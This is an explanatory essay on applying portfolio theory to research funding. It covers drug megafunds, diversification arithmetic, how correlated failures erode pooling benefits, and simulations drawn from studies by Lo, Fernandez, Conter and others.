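# Portfolio theory applied to research funding: pooling long-shot projects to reduce risk while keeping expected returns

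## What is a long-shot research project, and why is it hard to fund?

Portfolio theory is the part of finance concerned with combining investments. Its central result is that a collection of risky investments can be much less risky than any one of them, provided they do not all succeed or fail together. Since 2012 a group of financial economists, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has applied that result to scientific research. An investor would buy a share in a fund that owns a hundred or more experimental drugs instead of backing just one. Most of the drugs would fail, but the hope is that the few successes would pay for the rest dependably enough for pension funds and insurers to invest.

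*Funding Long Shots* (Hull, Lo and Stein, 2019) defines a long shot as a project with a low probability of success, a long wait before any money comes in, a large upfront investment, and a very large payoff relative to that investment if it succeeds. The combination makes these projects hard to fund. Other investments have only some of these features. A lottery ticket has terrible odds and a huge prize, but it costs little and pays out within days. A toll bridge costs a great deal and takes years, but engineers know how to build one.

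A cancer drug has all four features. *Can Financial Engineering Cure Cancer?* (Fagnan, Fernandez and colleagues, 2013) puts the chance of successfully developing one at 6.7% as of 2011, against 12.1% for other kinds of drug. Approval can take more than a decade and development can cost several hundred million dollars, but an approved drug can bring in billions of dollars a year until its patent expires. Fusion energy, which would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, is another standard example. A developer must pay for a large, complicated machine before learning whether it can sell power at a price anyone will pay. The odds are also harder to estimate than for drugs, because fusion developers don't have hundreds of past attempts to count.

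In their summary for the *Practitioner's Digest* (2019), Hull, Lo and Stein admit that long shots are "ill-defined" from the standpoint of academic finance, because phrases such as "low probability of success" depend on context. They argue that investors and entrepreneurs know the problem well enough when they meet it. That is probably true, but the loose definition covers very different projects. A hundred drugs with a 6.7% chance each should yield six or seven approvals on average, while a hundred projects with a one-in-a-thousand chance each would most likely yield nothing. A fund that suits one set could be hopeless for the other.

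### The valley of death

Investors and scientists use the phrase "valley of death" for a shortage of money between basic research and commercial development. In medicine, the shortage affects translational research, the work of turning a laboratory finding into a treatment that doctors can test in people. *Commercializing Biomedical Research Through Securitization Techniques* (Fernandez, Stein and Lo, 2012) reports that funding in 2010 was $48 billion for basic research, $6–7 billion for translational research and $127 billion for clinical development (trials in patients).

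Fernandez and colleagues' figure for clinical development may include a good deal of laboratory work, because they also give $127 billion as the drug industry's entire research budget for 2010. Fagnan and colleagues put clinical development at $125 billion, which doesn't settle whether laboratory work is included. PhRMA (2022), the trade association of large American drug companies, reported that its members spent $102.3 billion on research in 2021, including $15.1 billion on work before human testing and about $50.4 billion on the three main phases of human trials. That is roughly 30 cents on early work for every dollar on trials, a much smaller gap than the earlier figures suggest. But PhRMA's categories differ from those behind the earlier figures, and a large company's laboratory budget is of little help to a university scientist who has a new molecule but doesn't work in the industry.

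Newer national totals do not resolve this, because none of their categories corresponds to the valley. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, estimates US research and development spending for 2024 at $993 billion: $145 billion for basic research, $180 billion for applied research and $668 billion for development.

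The sums invested in young biotechnology companies are more telling. Most of this money is venture capital, which specialised funds invest in private companies in exchange for shares. A company's first substantial round is its seed round, and the next, usually much larger, is its Series A. Wu (2026), in *Biotech startup funding gap widens despite rebound in VC investment*, counted at least 68 companies that together raised more than $9.1 billion in the first half of 2026, the highest first-half total since the start of 2022. Most of them already had drugs in testing, and about 76% of the money came in rounds of $100 million or more. Seed and Series A funding, however, fell by 15% from a year earlier, to $4.4 billion, while total venture investment rose by 22%, according to BioCentury's *Seed and series A financing lagged biotech’s broader recovery in 1H26* (2026).

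Massachusetts, a centre of the industry, shows the same split. The average seed round there fell from $10.1 million in 2023 to $8.1 million in 2025, according to the *2025 Massachusetts Biopharma Funding and Pipeline Report* (2026) from MassBio, the state's industry association. By the first half of 2026 the average seed round was $4.65 million, while the average Series A round had grown to nearly $80 million, according to BioPharma Dive's *Young startups miss out on biotech venture funding rebound, MassBio says*. MassBio's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) reports that the number of seed rounds rose from 15 to 21, so investors were still starting companies, but with much less money for each.

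The shortage of early-stage funding could be a market correction rather than a "valley of death." *'It's certainly not easy'* (Maddox, 2026) reports that average seed funding for preclinical startups in Boston fell 40% over a year, and includes the view that the fall might be part of a return to normal. That view has some merit. BioCentury's early-stage total for 2026 is 47% below the peak of early 2021, and a peak is a poor baseline. A shortage of money also doesn't prove that good projects are going unfunded. Fagnan and colleagues cite figures showing that venture investments in the life sciences lost an average of 1% a year from 2001 through 2010, so people who had lived through that decade had good reason to put their money elsewhere.

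### Why investors stay away

Fernandez and colleagues argue instead that drug research had become riskier and more complex, and that the usual ways of funding it no longer suited it. Shareholders of listed companies see results every quarter and a share price every day, and they push managers toward projects that pay off soon. Venture funds are more patient but have far less money, and they depend on selling their companies when stock market investors are willing to buy. Even the fear that later funding might run out can put them off a sound technology, since a trial that stops halfway for lack of cash is usually worth very little.

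The long wait for returns also makes these projects hard to fund. A venture fund has a limited life, after which it must return its investors' money. A study by Kyle Briggs on turning Canadian research into companies found that returns may take longer to arrive than a typical fund lasts, as Lowey (2026) reports in *Broad investment of small amounts of capital in many startups outperforms concentrated*.

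Economists also disagree about why markets underfund long shots, or at least emphasize different reasons. Savona, Alberini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for a New Research Ecosystem*, stress the familiar point that inventors seldom capture the full value of what they invent, so private investors spend less on ambitious research than society would want. Hull, Lo and Stein, in the *Practitioner's Digest*, suggest that the problem may instead be the combination of high risk and the large investment needed to spread it.

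How much pooling helps depends on which explanation matters more. A large enough pool removes the obstacle of scale and risk, but if most of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it, a fund with a hundred projects has much the same problem as a company with one.

### The financial terms, with a coin

Suppose that a $100 bet pays $220 on heads and nothing on tails. The bettor gains 120% half the time and loses 100% the other half. The *expected return* is the average of all possible returns, each weighted by its probability, and here it is 10%. Nobody ever earns 10% on this bet, though. Both results lie 110 percentage points from the average, and that distance is the bet's *volatility*, the standard deviation of its returns. (Where results lie at different distances from the average, the standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance, so results far from the average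 count for more.)

If the bettor instead splits the $100 between two coins, $50 on each, two heads pay $220, one head pays $110 and two tails pay nothing. The expected return is still 10%, but the bettor now earns exactly 10% half the time, and the chance of losing everything drops from a half to a quarter. Volatility falls from 110% to about 78%, an effect called *diversification*.

Splitting the bet reduces risk here because the coins land independently. The *pairwise correlation* of their outcomes, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how far two results move together, is 0. If the coins were glued side by side with both heads facing up, they would always land alike, so the correlation would be 1 and splitting the bet would achieve nothing. If one coin were turned over before gluing, the correlation would be -1 and the bettor would collect $110 every time. Research projects rarely offset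 each other so exactly. Two cancer drugs that act on the same biological pathway, for example, may well fail for the same reason.

Borrowing changes who bears the risk. *Debt* is money that a borrower must repay, with interest, before the owners take anything. *Equity* is the owners' claim on whatever remains. Suppose the bettor puts up half of the two-coin stake, borrows the other $50, and promises to repay $70. The lender gets the $70 three times in four and nothing otherwise, for an expected return of 5%. The owner's expected return rises from 10% to 15%, but its volatility rises from 78% to about 112%. Using borrowed money to magnify gains and losses in this way is called *leverage*. With a single coin, the lender would lose everything half the time rather than a quarter of the time, which suggests why a pool can borrow where a lone project cannot.

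Unlike a coin flip, a drug takes years to pay off, so investors consider the payoff's *present value*. This is what a future sum is worth today, given what the money could have earned in the meantime. If investors can earn 10% a year elsewhere, $1 billion that arrives in ten years is worth about $386 million now. If it arrives in twenty years, it is worth about $149 million. A long shot's payoff has to be enormous partly to make up for this loss of value.

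### Where the idea came from

The economist Harry Markowitz worked out the mathematics of diversification in "Portfolio Selection" (1952). He advised judging a share by its effect on the return and volatility of the whole portfolio. A share that looks risky on its own can make a portfolio safer if it tends to rise when the others fall.

Economists who studied research reached a related idea in a different way. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Nelson (1959) examined when the US Air Force should pay for several competing designs at once. Nelson concluded that the case for doing so was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the full system. Early work on each design reduces the uncertainty before the buyer has to choose. Nelson developed the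 argument in a 1961 article, "Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts".

Nelson's problem differs somewhat from Markowitz's. An investor with ten shares earns the sum of their returns, but an air force with ten designs for the same aircraft wants one that works, so a second success adds little.

Following Markowitz, Fernandez and colleagues proposed in 2012 that "megafunds" of $5–30 billion hold biomedical projects at every stage of development. Part of the money would come from research-backed obligations, which are bonds that the fund repays from its projects' earnings. They chose bonds because the bond market is much larger than venture capital. In 2010, the American bond market stood at $35.2 trillion, compared with $176 billion for the venture capital industry. They introduced the idea with a hypothetical pool of 150 drug projects and ran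 a detailed simulation for cancer drugs. Hull, Lo and Stein later extended the argument to long shots in general.

### Three different aims

People who recommend pooling may want to make at least one success likely, make returns steadier, or raise the average return. These goals are easy to confuse. Fernandez and colleagues note that the likelihood of success rises with the number of programmes, then add almost immediately that revenues become more certain. Both claims are true, but they are distinct, and neither implies that the average return goes up.

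If a funder backs twenty independent projects of equal cost, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. A charity that wants a treatment for one disease may care only about that chance, a view close to Nelson's. An investor also needs to know how much a success pays. If it pays fifteen times the cost of one project, a fund with exactly one success loses a quarter of its money.

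A larger pool makes the result steadier, because the share of projects that succeed tends to stay closer to 5%, but it doesn't change the average result. In this example the average is a 25% loss, so a fund with two thousand such projects would almost certainly lose about a quarter of its money. If each success returned forty times the cost of a project, the fund would double its money on average, and a larger pool would make that gain more dependable.

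Fernandez and colleagues simulated cancer megafunds that earned their owners 8.9–11.4% a year on average, which they describe as less than venture capitalists typically require. But they think a megafund could spend its money better than small companies do. A company with one or two drugs tends to carry on until the cash runs out, since everyone's job depends on those drugs, whereas a fund with many can drop a failure early and move the money to something more promising. That might well raise the average return, but the gain would come from better management rather than from pooling itself, and a manager who kept funding bad projects would lose it however many projects the fund held.

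## How does pooling lower risk without lowering the expected return?

Suppose a fund invests equally in N research projects. Each costs C, has a probability p of success, and pays X if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Assume also that the projects are independent, so knowing one project's result doesn't change another's probability of success. No real set of projects fits these assumptions exactly, but they make the effect of pooling easy to calculate.

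### The formula

A single project has an expected payoff of pX, so its expected return is:

μ = pX/C − 1

To find its volatility, score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The average score is p. A success lies 1 − p above that average and a failure lies p below it, so the average squared distance, which statisticians call the *variance*, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p². This simplifies to p(1 − p). Volatility is the square root of the variance, and a success brings in X/C for each dollar invested, so the volatility of the project's return is:

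σ = (X/C) × √(p(1 − p))

The pool's return is the average of N such returns. Each has an expected value of μ, so their average does too. This would be true even if the projects were not independent.

Volatility is different. The variance of a sum equals the individual variances added together, plus a term for each pair of projects that reflects how far their results move together. A pool of ten projects has ten variances and 45 pairs. When the projects are independent, every pair term is zero, so the N returns have a total variance of Nσ². Turning the sum into an average means dividing it by N, which divides the variance by N² and leaves σ²/N. The pool's volatility is therefore:

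σ/√N

Funding four times as many projects halves the volatility, and funding a hundred times as many cuts it by nine-tenths. These reductions depend heavily on the projects' outcomes being independent. Markowitz argued in *Portfolio Selection* that diversification cannot remove all the variance from a share portfolio because "the returns from securities are too intercorrelated". Research projects share some risks too.

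### The 150-drug example

Fernandez and colleagues illustrated the effect in 2012 with a drug that costs $200 million to develop, earns nothing for ten years and has a 5% chance of success. If it succeeds, it earns $2 billion a year from year 11 to year 20. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth $12.3 billion in year 10. To get their money that year, investors would have to find a buyer at that price.

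The expected payoff is 5% of $12.3 billion, or about $614 million. That is 3.07 times the cost, a return of 11.9% a year over ten years. But an investor in a single drug has a 95% chance of losing everything and a 5% chance of earning 51% a year.

A fund with 150 of these drugs would have seven or eight successes on average, worth about $92 billion. The drugs would cost $30 billion, so the expected payoff is again 3.07 times the cost and the expected return is still 11.9% a year. But the chance of at least one success rises from 5% to 99.95% (1 − 0.95¹⁵⁰). Annualised volatility falls from about 423% to 34.6%, because it is divided by the square root of 150, which is a little over 12.

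However, the fund needs at least three successes to recover its $30 billion. The chance of having fewer is about 1.8%, compared with a 95% chance of loss for a single drug.

Pooling changes the typical result much more than the average one. A single drug usually loses everything and rarely makes an enormous gain, so the average describes neither outcome. Even a fund with 13 drugs is slightly more likely than not to have no successes. As the pool grows, its return tends to settle near the expected return, by the law of large numbers. With 150 drugs, the most likely result is seven successes, which would earn 11.1% a year. There is a 94% chance of between three and twelve successes, which would earn between 2% and 17% a year.

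### Where the 423% comes from

An annual volatility of 34.6% may seem odd for a fund with a 94% chance of earning between 2% and 17% a year. The apparent mismatch comes from how Fernandez and colleagues converted a ten-year figure into an annual one.

A successful drug pays about 61.4 times its cost. Multiplying this by √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.218, gives a volatility of about 1,340% over ten years. Dividing by √10 gives about 423% a year. This conversion would be right if the ten-year return were the sum of ten independent yearly returns, since the ten-year variance would then be ten times the yearly variance.

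A drug project has no yearly returns of this kind. It pays nothing for a decade and then either succeeds or fails. Even for investments with monthly returns, the rule is only approximate, because compounding multiplies returns rather than adding them. *What's Wrong with Multiplying by the Square Root of Twelve (Digest Summary)* (Joshi, 2013) explains that converting monthly volatility this way introduces a bias that depends on the average return. One remedy is to use the logarithms of returns, which do add. This works for ordinary investment funds but not for long shots, because a total loss leaves nothing and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

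The 423% volatility is also a poor guide to how much an investor could lose, which is at most 100% of the investment. Volatility counts returns above the average as well as below it, and 95% of a single drug's variance comes from the possibility that it succeeds and returns far more than the average.

An alternative is to convert each possible result to an annual return before calculating the average and the volatility. *Parallel Discovery of Alzheimer Therapeutics* (Lo, Ho and colleagues, 2013) shows how much the order matters, using a $100 investment that pays either nothing or $300 after two years, with equal probability. The expected payoff of $150 is equivalent to 22.5% a year. But the two possible annual returns are −100% and about +73%, which average −13.4%. Averaging the annual returns always gives the lower figure when results are uncertain, and the gap widens as the investment becomes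 longer or more volatile.

For the 2012 example, the second method gives these results:

| | One drug | 150 drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Average first, then annualise: expected return | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Average first, then annualise: volatility | 423% | 34.6% |
| Annualise first, then average: expected return | −92.5% | 11.1% |
| Annualise first, then average: volatility | 33% | 5% |

The expected payoff per dollar is 3.07 with or without pooling. Pooling appears to raise the expected return greatly on the second method because that method averages annual growth rates, and 95% of single drugs have an annual return of −100%, which pulls their average down to −92.5%. The claim that pooling leaves the expected return unchanged is about expected payoffs, not the average of annual growth rates.

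Lo and colleagues see no clear reason to use one method in every case. They preferred the second for their main results because it was more conservative. Venture capitalists usually calculate the payoff of a whole portfolio before annualising it, which resembles the first method. Volatilities from the two methods are not directly comparable.

### Rare diseases and the Sharpe ratio

Investors often combine return and risk in a single number, usually the *Sharpe ratio*. To calculate it, they subtract the annual return on a risk-free investment, such as short-term government debt, from the expected annual return, then divide the result by annual volatility. A ratio of 0.5 means that the investor expects half a percentage point of extra return for each percentage point of volatility. Pooling N independent projects divides volatility by √N without changing the expected return, so it multiplies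 the Sharpe ratio by √N.

In *Applications of Portfolio Theory to Accelerating Biomedical Innovation*, Kumar, Lo and colleagues (2024) calculated the ratio for rare-disease treatments. All of them founded or help run BridgeBio Pharma, a company that develops drugs for genetic diseases, so they have a stake in the result. In their example, a drug costs $75 million, takes seven years to test and has a 25% chance of approval. An approved drug earns $150 million a year for the 13 years left on its patent, which makes it worth about $1.1 billion in year 7. They assumed independent projects and a risk-free return of 5%, and annualised by the first method. The capital and the chance of loss in the table follow from the same assumptions.

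| Projects | Capital | Chance of losing money | Expected annual return | Annualised volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75 million | 75% | 19.8% | 232.5% | 0.06 |
| 5 | $375 million | 24% | 19.8% | 104.0% | 0.14 |
| 10 | $750 million | 6% | 19.8% | 73.5% | 0.20 |
| 25 | $1.9 billion | 0.7% | 19.8% | 46.5% | 0.32 |
| 50 | $3.8 billion | 0.05% | 19.8% | 32.9% | 0.45 |
| 75 | $5.6 billion | under 0.01% | 19.8% | 26.8% | 0.55 |
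| 100 | $7.5 billion | under 0.01% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 0.64 |

The first few projects added to the pool reduce risk the most. Going from one project to 25 lowers volatility by 186 percentage points and requires $1.8 billion of extra capital, while going from 25 to 100 lowers it by only another 23 points and requires $5.6 billion more.

Kumar and colleagues compare these ratios with 0.50 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the five years to August 2024. On their figures, a fund would need about 62 independent projects, costing almost $4.7 billion, to match it. But the comparison is shaky. They used a 5% risk-free return for the whole period, which lowers the index's ratio, although American short-term interest rates were close to zero for about two of those years. The annualising problem matters even more. Lo (2002) warned in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* that multiplying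 a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 does not in general give a correct annual one. If Kumar and colleagues had annualised each possible result first, the ratio for 25 projects would have been about 1.9 instead of 0.32. The index's ratio would also rise on that basis, since seven-year averages vary less than single years, but by a smaller factor. The table reliably shows how risk falls as projects are added, but not whether the pool is a better investment than the stock market.

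The rare-disease pool needs far fewer projects than the 2012 pool mainly because its odds are better. If a pool's volatility is expressed as a fraction of its expected payoff, the cost and the size of the prize cancel out, leaving:

√((1 − p)/(pN))

By this measure, a pool of 24 projects with a 25% chance of success each is as steady as a pool of 150 projects with a 5% chance each. The first pool would cost $1.8 billion and the second $30 billion. If each project had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the same steadiness would require about 7,900 projects, which would cost almost $1.6 trillion at $200 million each. The formula is still correct for very long odds, but it is of little practical use.

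### The price of pooling

The $30 billion for the 2012 pool equaled about a sixth of all the money in American venture capital in 2010. The industry had grown to $1.2 trillion by the end of 2023, according to Kumar and colleagues, but that money funds software and everything else as well as drugs. The example may overstate the cost somewhat, because it assumes every project uses the full $200 million, while a real fund could stop paying for a drug that failed early.

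Trying one drug at a time and stopping at the first success would take too long to be a practical way for a fund to save capital. Lo and colleagues calculate that if each attempt takes ten years and has a 5% chance of success, the first success would take 200 years on average.

Pooling reduces the risk per dollar invested, but the total risk grows as the fund adds drugs. The standard deviation of the payoff is about $2.7 billion for one drug and about $33 billion for the whole pool, so an investor who paid for all 150 drugs alone would face much larger swings than an investor who paid for one. An investor with $200 million benefits by buying a 150th of the fund instead of a whole drug, which cuts the standard deviation of the payoff from $2.7 billion to about $220 million. A megafund needs many such investors, or it needs to borrow against its projects.

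Growing larger may also lower a fund's expected return. The formula assumes identical projects, but a fund that has bought the best ones must buy worse ones to keep growing. Fernandez, Lo and Stein (2015), in *Frequently Asked Questions About Megafunds*, acknowledge that investing in many projects may reduce the average return. The 2012 paper cites research in which the returns of venture capital funds peaked at a size of $100–250 million and declined above $500 million, and notes that larger funds tend to attract more mediocre opportunities. Fernandez and colleagues reply that a megafund can offer a lower return because its investors bear less risk.

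That is a reasonable reply, but the example leaves little room for worse projects. If the average chance of success fell from 5% to 4.2%, the expected return would fall from 11.9% to 10% a year, the rate Fernandez and colleagues used to value the drug's future income. At 4%, it would be 9.4%. A change this small would be very hard to notice when choosing drugs. Even a fund with 150 drugs would probably not detect it afterwards, because it would have about six successes instead of seven or eight.

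### Projects that pooling cannot rescue

Pooling does not fix an expected return that is too low to begin with. Lo and colleagues considered a pool of 49 Alzheimer's projects that would cost $500 million each and take ten years. The returns they report imply a payoff of about $12.3 billion per success. If each project has an independent 5% chance of success, the pool has a 92% chance of at least one success. Yet its expected return is only 2.1% a year, or −6.6% if each result is annualised before averaging. The 2012 example had an expected return of 11.9% with the same odds, payoff and wait, so the higher cost alone accounts for the difference.

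Raising each project's chance of success to 10% would increase the expected return, annualised after averaging, to 9.4% a year, and a 15% chance would increase it to 13.9%. Adding projects at the original odds would not help. If government debt paid 5%, the Sharpe ratio would be about −0.02 for one project and −0.12 for 49, and it would keep falling as the fund grew, because investors would become more certain of earning less than they could have without taking any risk.

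## How much of the benefit does correlation remove?

Pooling N projects divides volatility by √N only when the projects are independent. If they tend to fail together, the covariance between each pair adds to the pool's variance. A fund with 150 drugs has 11,175 pairs, so even a weak correlation between the drugs can greatly increase the variance.

### The formula with correlation

Suppose again that each of N projects has a return with volatility σ. Now let ρ be the pairwise correlation between the outcomes of any two. The covariance of their returns, which measures how far they move together, is ρσ². The N returns together have N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², since each pair counts twice. Dividing by N², as before, gives:

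pool variance = σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

As the fund adds projects, 1/N shrinks toward zero but the other term approaches ρ. If the correlation is positive, the variance therefore can't fall below ρσ².

A convenient way to express the damage is to ask how many independent projects would have the same volatility. That effective number is:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

It can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Outcome correlation | 20 projects | 150 projects | 1,000 projects | Upper limit |
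|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 60.2 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 17.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5 |

With an outcome correlation of 0.2, pooling 150 projects reduces risk only about as much as pooling five independent ones. In the 150-drug example that Fernandez and colleagues gave in 2012, this correlation would raise annualised volatility from 34.6% to about 192%, while the expected return would stay at 11.9% a year. A portfolio of 20 drugs would be only slightly more volatile than one of 150, and would cost $4 billion instead of $30 billion.

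For long shots, an outcome correlation of 0.2 is a strong link. If each drug has a 5% chance of success, then once one drug has succeeded, the chance that any other given drug succeeds rises to 24% (in general, p + ρ(1 − p)). That might be true of two drugs with the same mechanism, but it is hard to believe of a cancer drug and a migraine treatment.

### Hidden correlation

Many simulations specify a different correlation, and the two are easy to confuse. The modeller gives each project a hidden score drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). A project with a 5% chance of success succeeds if its score lands in the top 5%. The scores share a common component, so they tend to be high or low together, and the modeller chooses the correlation between them. Bank researchers have long used this method, called a *Gaussian copula*, to model loans that default together. *Probabilistic Modeling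 of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) adapts it to startups, with shared components such as the stock market and the startup's industry.

Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Picking Winners*, give the formula that converts one correlation into the other. If J is the chance that both projects succeed, and both have the same chance p, then:

outcome correlation = (J − p²) / (p(1 − p))

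If two projects each have a 5% chance of success and are independent, the chance that both succeed, J, is 0.25%. A hidden correlation of 0.2 between their scores raises J to about 0.525%, which makes the outcome correlation about 0.058. The outcome correlation is much lower than the hidden one because most of the shared movement in the scores happens in the middle of the bell curve, where both projects fail anyway.

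The conversion depends on the odds. These are the results for a hidden correlation of 0.2:

| Chance of success | Outcome correlation | Effective number in a pool of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.024 | 33 |
| 5% | 0.058 | 16 |
| 25% | 0.113 | 8 |
| 50% | 0.128 | 7 |

At a 5% success rate, an outcome correlation of 0.2 requires a hidden correlation of about 0.49. So "a correlation of 0.2" could mean that 150 long shots are worth five independent ones, if it refers to outcomes, or sixteen, if it refers to the hidden correlation.

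A drop to the equivalent of sixteen independent projects is still a large loss of diversification. With a hidden correlation of 0.2, the chance that the 2012 fund gets fewer than the three successes it needs rises from 1.8% to about 31%. The chance of at least one success falls from 99.95% to about 90%.

The outcome correlation alone doesn't determine the risk either. Babbs and Johnson (1999) showed in *Severe loss probabilities in portfolio credit risk models* that a default probability and a default correlation only loosely determine the chance of a severe loss on a pool of loans. The same is true of the 150 drugs. Suppose they are usually independent, but 5.8% of the time they all succeed or all fail together. Each drug still has a 5% chance of success and each pair still has an outcome correlation of 0.058, but the chance of fewer than three successes is about 7% instead of 31%. An investor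 therefore needs to know why projects fail together as well as how often.

### What makes projects fail together

In drug development, the most obvious shared risk is the biological target, the molecule or process in the body that a drug acts on. If the target does not drive the disease, every drug aimed at it will fail, however well made. Conter and Ion (2025), in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, give the example of drugs that block the insulin-like growth factor 1 receptor. Companies and universities tested 16 of them in 183 trials, and all the trials failed. Drugs that share a target can also succeed together. PD-1 and PD-L1 are two proteins that help tumours escape the immune system. After early trials showed that blocking either one could treat cancer, at least nine antibodies against them won approval in the United States.

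Projects can also share a method. Drugs with similar chemical structures may have the same toxic side effect, and two fusion companies that rely on the same kind of magnet would both suffer if it proved too fragile. Projects can share a regulator too, and a stricter standard of evidence applies to every drug under review.

The funding market can stop projects that have nothing scientific in common. Conter and Ion found that lack of money accounted for 2.2% of terminated American trials in 2000 and 7.8% in 2023. Such terminations were more common when investor sentiment was poor, when few companies were listing their shares and when the stock market was volatile. Long, uncertain projects are likely to magnify any financing trouble that comes with market cycles, according to *Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation*. A fund with enough cash to finish its trials avoids part of this risk,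 but it may still have to sell its successful drugs in a bad market.

Competition between researchers may add to the problem. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, modelled two teams that each choose a project from a range. The more similar the projects are, the more highly correlated their results. As with Nelson's competing aircraft designs, society benefits only from the better result, and the winner takes the whole reward. They concluded that the teams choose projects that are too similar.

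For example, suppose that a discovery is worth $100 million and that both teams use the same popular method, which has a 40% chance of working. They succeed or fail together and split the prize, so each expects $20 million and society expects $40 million. If one team switched to an unrelated method with a 24% chance, the chance of at least one success would rise to 54.4%, and society would expect $54.4 million. But the team that switched would expect only $19.2 million, slightly less than before, while its rival would expect $35.2 million. A fund that owned both teams would gain from the switch.

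The result depends on Dasgupta and Maskin's assumption that unusual projects are more expensive or less likely to work. That seems reasonable for much of science, where unpopular methods have fewer trained people and less equipment. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither society nor firms have any preference for correlation in itself. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* shows that competition can instead lead firms to spread their research too widely, when doing so lets them block rivals from particular paths. Dasgupta and Maskin called their conclusion tentative, though they ended by telling academics that their projects are "far too similar".

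### Simulations with assumed correlations

In *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, Lo and Siah (2021) simulated a fund with 23 rare-disease drugs that had not yet entered human trials. The fund raised $575 million, a little over half of it borrowed, and aimed to sell each drug after it passed phase 2, the trial stage that usually gives the first good evidence of whether a drug works.

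They looked for historical estimates of the correlation between drug projects and found none. They therefore assumed 0.2 for every pair, through a Gaussian copula, and considered this fairly conservative because many rare diseases come from faults in single, unrelated genes. If the 0.2 applies to the hidden scores, as is usual with this method, the outcome correlation at each stage of testing is between 0.11 and 0.13. They also assumed a correlation of 0.2 between the drugs' valuations. Then they varied the correlation between trial results, running 100,000 simulations for each value:

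| Assumed correlation | Expected annual return to owners | Sharpe ratio | Chance that owners lose money | Chance of more than 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 0.93 | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 11.4% | 0.71 | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| 0.2 | 11.0% | 0.59 | 19.3% | 14.5% |
| 0.3 | 10.6% | 0.49 | 22.2% | 17.5% |
| 0.4 | 10.3% | 0.44 | 24.4% | 20.2% |

Correlation made both very bad and very good results more common. The owners' chance of a loss more than doubled between the first row and the last, and the chance of a very high return tripled. Nearly half of the fall in the Sharpe ratio came from the first step, from 0 to 0.1, so assuming independence is a serious error even where the true correlation is small. (The risk to the fund's lenders rose as well.)

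These results may understate the harm from correlation, because the more correlated funds also had better drugs on average, which offset part of the damage. The average number of drugs that the fund sold in phase 3, the last and most valuable stage, rose from 3.6 with no correlation to 4.9 at a correlation of 0.4. Correlation by itself shouldn't change the average number of successes. One possible explanation is that the same hidden component helped a drug through several stages in a row, which would raise its overall chance of success.

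*Financing repurposed drugs for rare diseases*, a later case study of the company Unravel Biosciences, also assumes, rather than estimates, a correlation of 0.2 for both success and commercial value in a portfolio of eight drugs.

Experts can estimate the correlation for each pair of projects, which avoids assuming a single number for all of them. Chaudhuri, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *A Portfolio Approach to Accelerate Therapeutic Innovation in Ovarian Cancer*, listed 25 hypothetical drug projects, each based on a real one, and had physicians rate how strongly the outcomes in each of the 300 pairs would be correlated. Chaudhuri and colleagues converted the ratings of low, low–medium, medium–high and high to correlations of 0.10, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.90.

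They then adjusted the correlations to the nearest set that was mathematically possible, because ratings made one pair at a time can contradict each other. For example, if projects A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62.

Each project had a 12.6% chance of going from phase 1, the first human trials, to approval. An approved drug was worth $2.1 billion. For a fund with only private money and only early-stage drugs, the results were:

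| Correlation between projects | Expected annual return | Chance of loss | Average total return in the worst quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 15.2% | −17.4% |
| Physicians' ratings | 8.5% | 31.4% | −80.3% |
| 0.4 for every pair | 7.3% | 38.7% | −99.6% |
| 0.8 for every pair | 3.8% | 63.4% | −100% |

With the physicians' ratings, all 25 projects failed in 17.0% of simulations. If the projects had been independent, all 25 would have failed about 3.4% of the time. A fund with 13 independent projects would face the same 17.0% chance of complete failure.

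The ratings are more informative than assuming the same correlation for every pair, because they show that some pairs of projects have much more in common than others. But the physicians supplied only the ranking, and Chaudhuri and colleagues chose the numbers, with nothing between 0.25 and 0.75. The numbers are labelled as correlations between project outcomes, but if the simulation applied them to hidden scores, a rating of 0.25 would mean an outcome correlation of only about 0.11 at these odds.

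### Evidence from drugs with the same target

Conter and Ion tried to replace such assumptions with data. They used two commercial databases to compare the outcomes of 30,546 drug projects that had reached human trials with the approval rates of other projects aimed at the same target. When the others' approval rate was one percentage point higher, a project's own chance of approval was 0.94 points higher. The others' approval rate alone accounted for 20.5% of the variation in outcomes (R²). Controlling for disease type, target family and mechanism family barely changed either number.

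These figures imply an average outcome correlation of about 0.22 between projects with the same target, though Conter and Ion did not calculate it. The slope of 0.94 is the covariance between a project's result and the others' average, divided by the variance of that average. R² is the same covariance squared, divided by the product of that variance and the variance of a single result. Dividing R² by the slope gives the covariance divided by the variance of a single result, which is the average correlation. At the 20.8% approval rate in their data, this corresponds to a hidden correlation of about 0.39.

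This figure probably overstates the risk that a fund would face. Some of the correlation was foreseeable, because some targets already had an approved drug when later companies chose them, and an investor who knew this would have given the later drugs better odds. The projects also ran at different times, so a fund could have dropped the later ones when the first failed. Finally, one drug tested in two diseases counts as two projects in the data, so some of the correlation may come from comparing a drug with itself.

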